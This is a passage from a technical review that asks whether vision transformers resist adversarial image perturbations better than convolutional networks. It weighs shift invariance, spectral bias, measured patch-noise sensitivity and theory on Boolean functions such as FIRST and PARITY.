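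In the padding experiment of Singla and colleagues, by contrast, the filters were as wide as the images at every level of padding, so short kernels cannot explain why robustness fell as shift consistency rose. The images were also small and simple, like the digits on which Ortega Caro and colleagues found little difference in frequency between architectures. Singla and colleagues did not measure the frequencies of their perturbations, but a move toward fine detail is unlikely to explain their result. Invariance probably had an effect of its own in this experiment.

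To measure the two effects and test whether they multiply, researchers could use photographs to train four kinds of network: those with only shift invariance, only the bias from short kernels, both, or neither. A network with full-width kernels and global average pooling would have only the invariance, and one with short kernels and a fully connected last layer would have only the bias.

### Spectral bias

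Transformers might also be more robust because they learn smoother functions. All neural networks favor smooth functions to some degree. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves of a single variable. It learned the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were up to ten times as strong. Small random changes to the trained weights also disturbed the fast waves much more than the slow ones. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) supports the finding about learning order with theory for simplified networks and experiments on deeper ones.

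Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, controlled the frequency of the function and the frequency of the image detail separately. They altered the training labels by an amount proportional to

1 + sin(2πf ⟨X, V⟩),

where X is the image, V is a fixed pattern, and ⟨X, V⟩ measures how much of the pattern the image contains. The number f sets how fast the function varies, and V sets which image detail it responds to. A smooth function can therefore depend entirely on fine detail.

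In practice, the data connect the two kinds of frequency. Suppose two classes differ by 0.6 in the strength of a broad pattern and by 0.004 in the strength of a fine one. To separate their scores by 1, a linear function needs a slope of about 1.7 along the broad pattern but 250 along the fine one. Rahaman and colleagues argue that a network's maximum slope can grow only gradually during training, because the size of the weights limits it. A network would then learn to use fine patterns late, and an attacker could cancel them with small changes to the image.

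Two observations fit this account. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks most readily learned functions of the low image frequencies common in photographs. When Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 at different stages of training, the perturbations moved from low to high frequencies and generally became smaller. But these observations are of convolutional networks, so spectral bias can explain the robustness gap only if it is stronger in transformers.

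### The sensitivity of transformers

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, compared the architectures by adding random noise to one patch of an image at a time. They measured sensitivity as the share of patches where the noise changed the predicted label, averaged over training images. On CIFAR-10, with the same optimizer and similar training accuracy, sensitivity was 0.0050 and 0.0014 for two vision transformers, and 0.0827 and 0.3673 for the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. ConvMixer also uses patches but scored 0.0829, so cutting the image into patches does not explain the transformers' low sensitivity. Larger pretrained networks differed much less on ImageNet, where ViT-L/16 scored 0.0191 and a ConvNeXt scored 0.0342.

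Random noise in one patch is a poor model of an adversarial attack. For a linear score on a standard ImageNet input, an attacker who chooses the best direction changes the score about 390 times as much as typical random noise with the same ℓ2 norm, a ratio that is roughly the square root of the number of pixel values. An attack also usually covers the whole image, and the difference between the architectures was smaller when Vasudeva and colleagues spread their noise over the whole input.

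The ranking of fully connected networks also suggests that the two properties differ. On Fashion-MNIST, Vasudeva and colleagues measured sensitivities to patch noise of 0.0505 and 0.0559 for two fully connected networks, slightly higher than the 0.0453 for a convolutional one. Singla and colleagues found fully connected networks more robust to adversarial attacks than convolutional ones on the same dataset. The two studies did not use identical networks, but low sensitivity to patch noise does not guarantee a high rank under attack.

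Vasudeva and colleagues showed that lowering a transformer's sensitivity can improve its robustness to image corruptions. They trained one version on noisy images and another with a penalty for changing its output under patch noise. Both became more accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, especially those with noise or blur. The penalty also made the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights, which is the aim of sharpness-aware minimization. The transformer trained with sharpness-aware minimization was the most robust in the comparison by Shao and colleagues, so low sensitivity may also help against attacks, but Vasudeva and colleagues tested only corruptions.

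Their theory does not connect smoothness with image frequency either. It covers infinitely wide transformers with a simplified attention that omits the softmax, on inputs made of bits. The easiest functions to learn combine few bits, with even and odd numbers of bits ranked separately. The ranking does not depend on which bits a function combines. If the bits were pixels, scrambling them would not change the ranking, so this bias cannot favour broad patterns over fine ones. The simplified transformer's kernel depends only on the dot product of two inputs, as does a fully connected network's kernel when all inputs have the same length. The theorem therefore does not explain why transformers would be less sensitive than fully connected networks.

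### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Other theoretical work on bit strings studies ordinary attention. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers fit random labels with less sensitive functions than LSTMs do, an older kind of network for sequences. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proved that transformers can compute highly sensitive functions, but that on long inputs, tiny changes to the weights tend to make these functions much less sensitive. Training is therefore unlikely to find the highly sensitive functions.

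*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) considers functions for which every input contains at least one bit that changes the output when flipped. In its model, a randomly initialized transformer has zero probability of computing such a function. The theory predicts that transformers are practically unable to learn FIRST, which returns the first bit of the input, yet they learn it well at practical input lengths.

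FIRST also shows why low average sensitivity is not enough for adversarial robustness. On a 1,000-bit input, flipping a random bit changes the output of FIRST with probability 1/1,000, but always changes the output of PARITY, which computes whether the number of ones is odd. FIRST is therefore a thousand times less sensitive on average, yet an attacker who can choose which bit to flip can change the output of either function with one flip, on any input.
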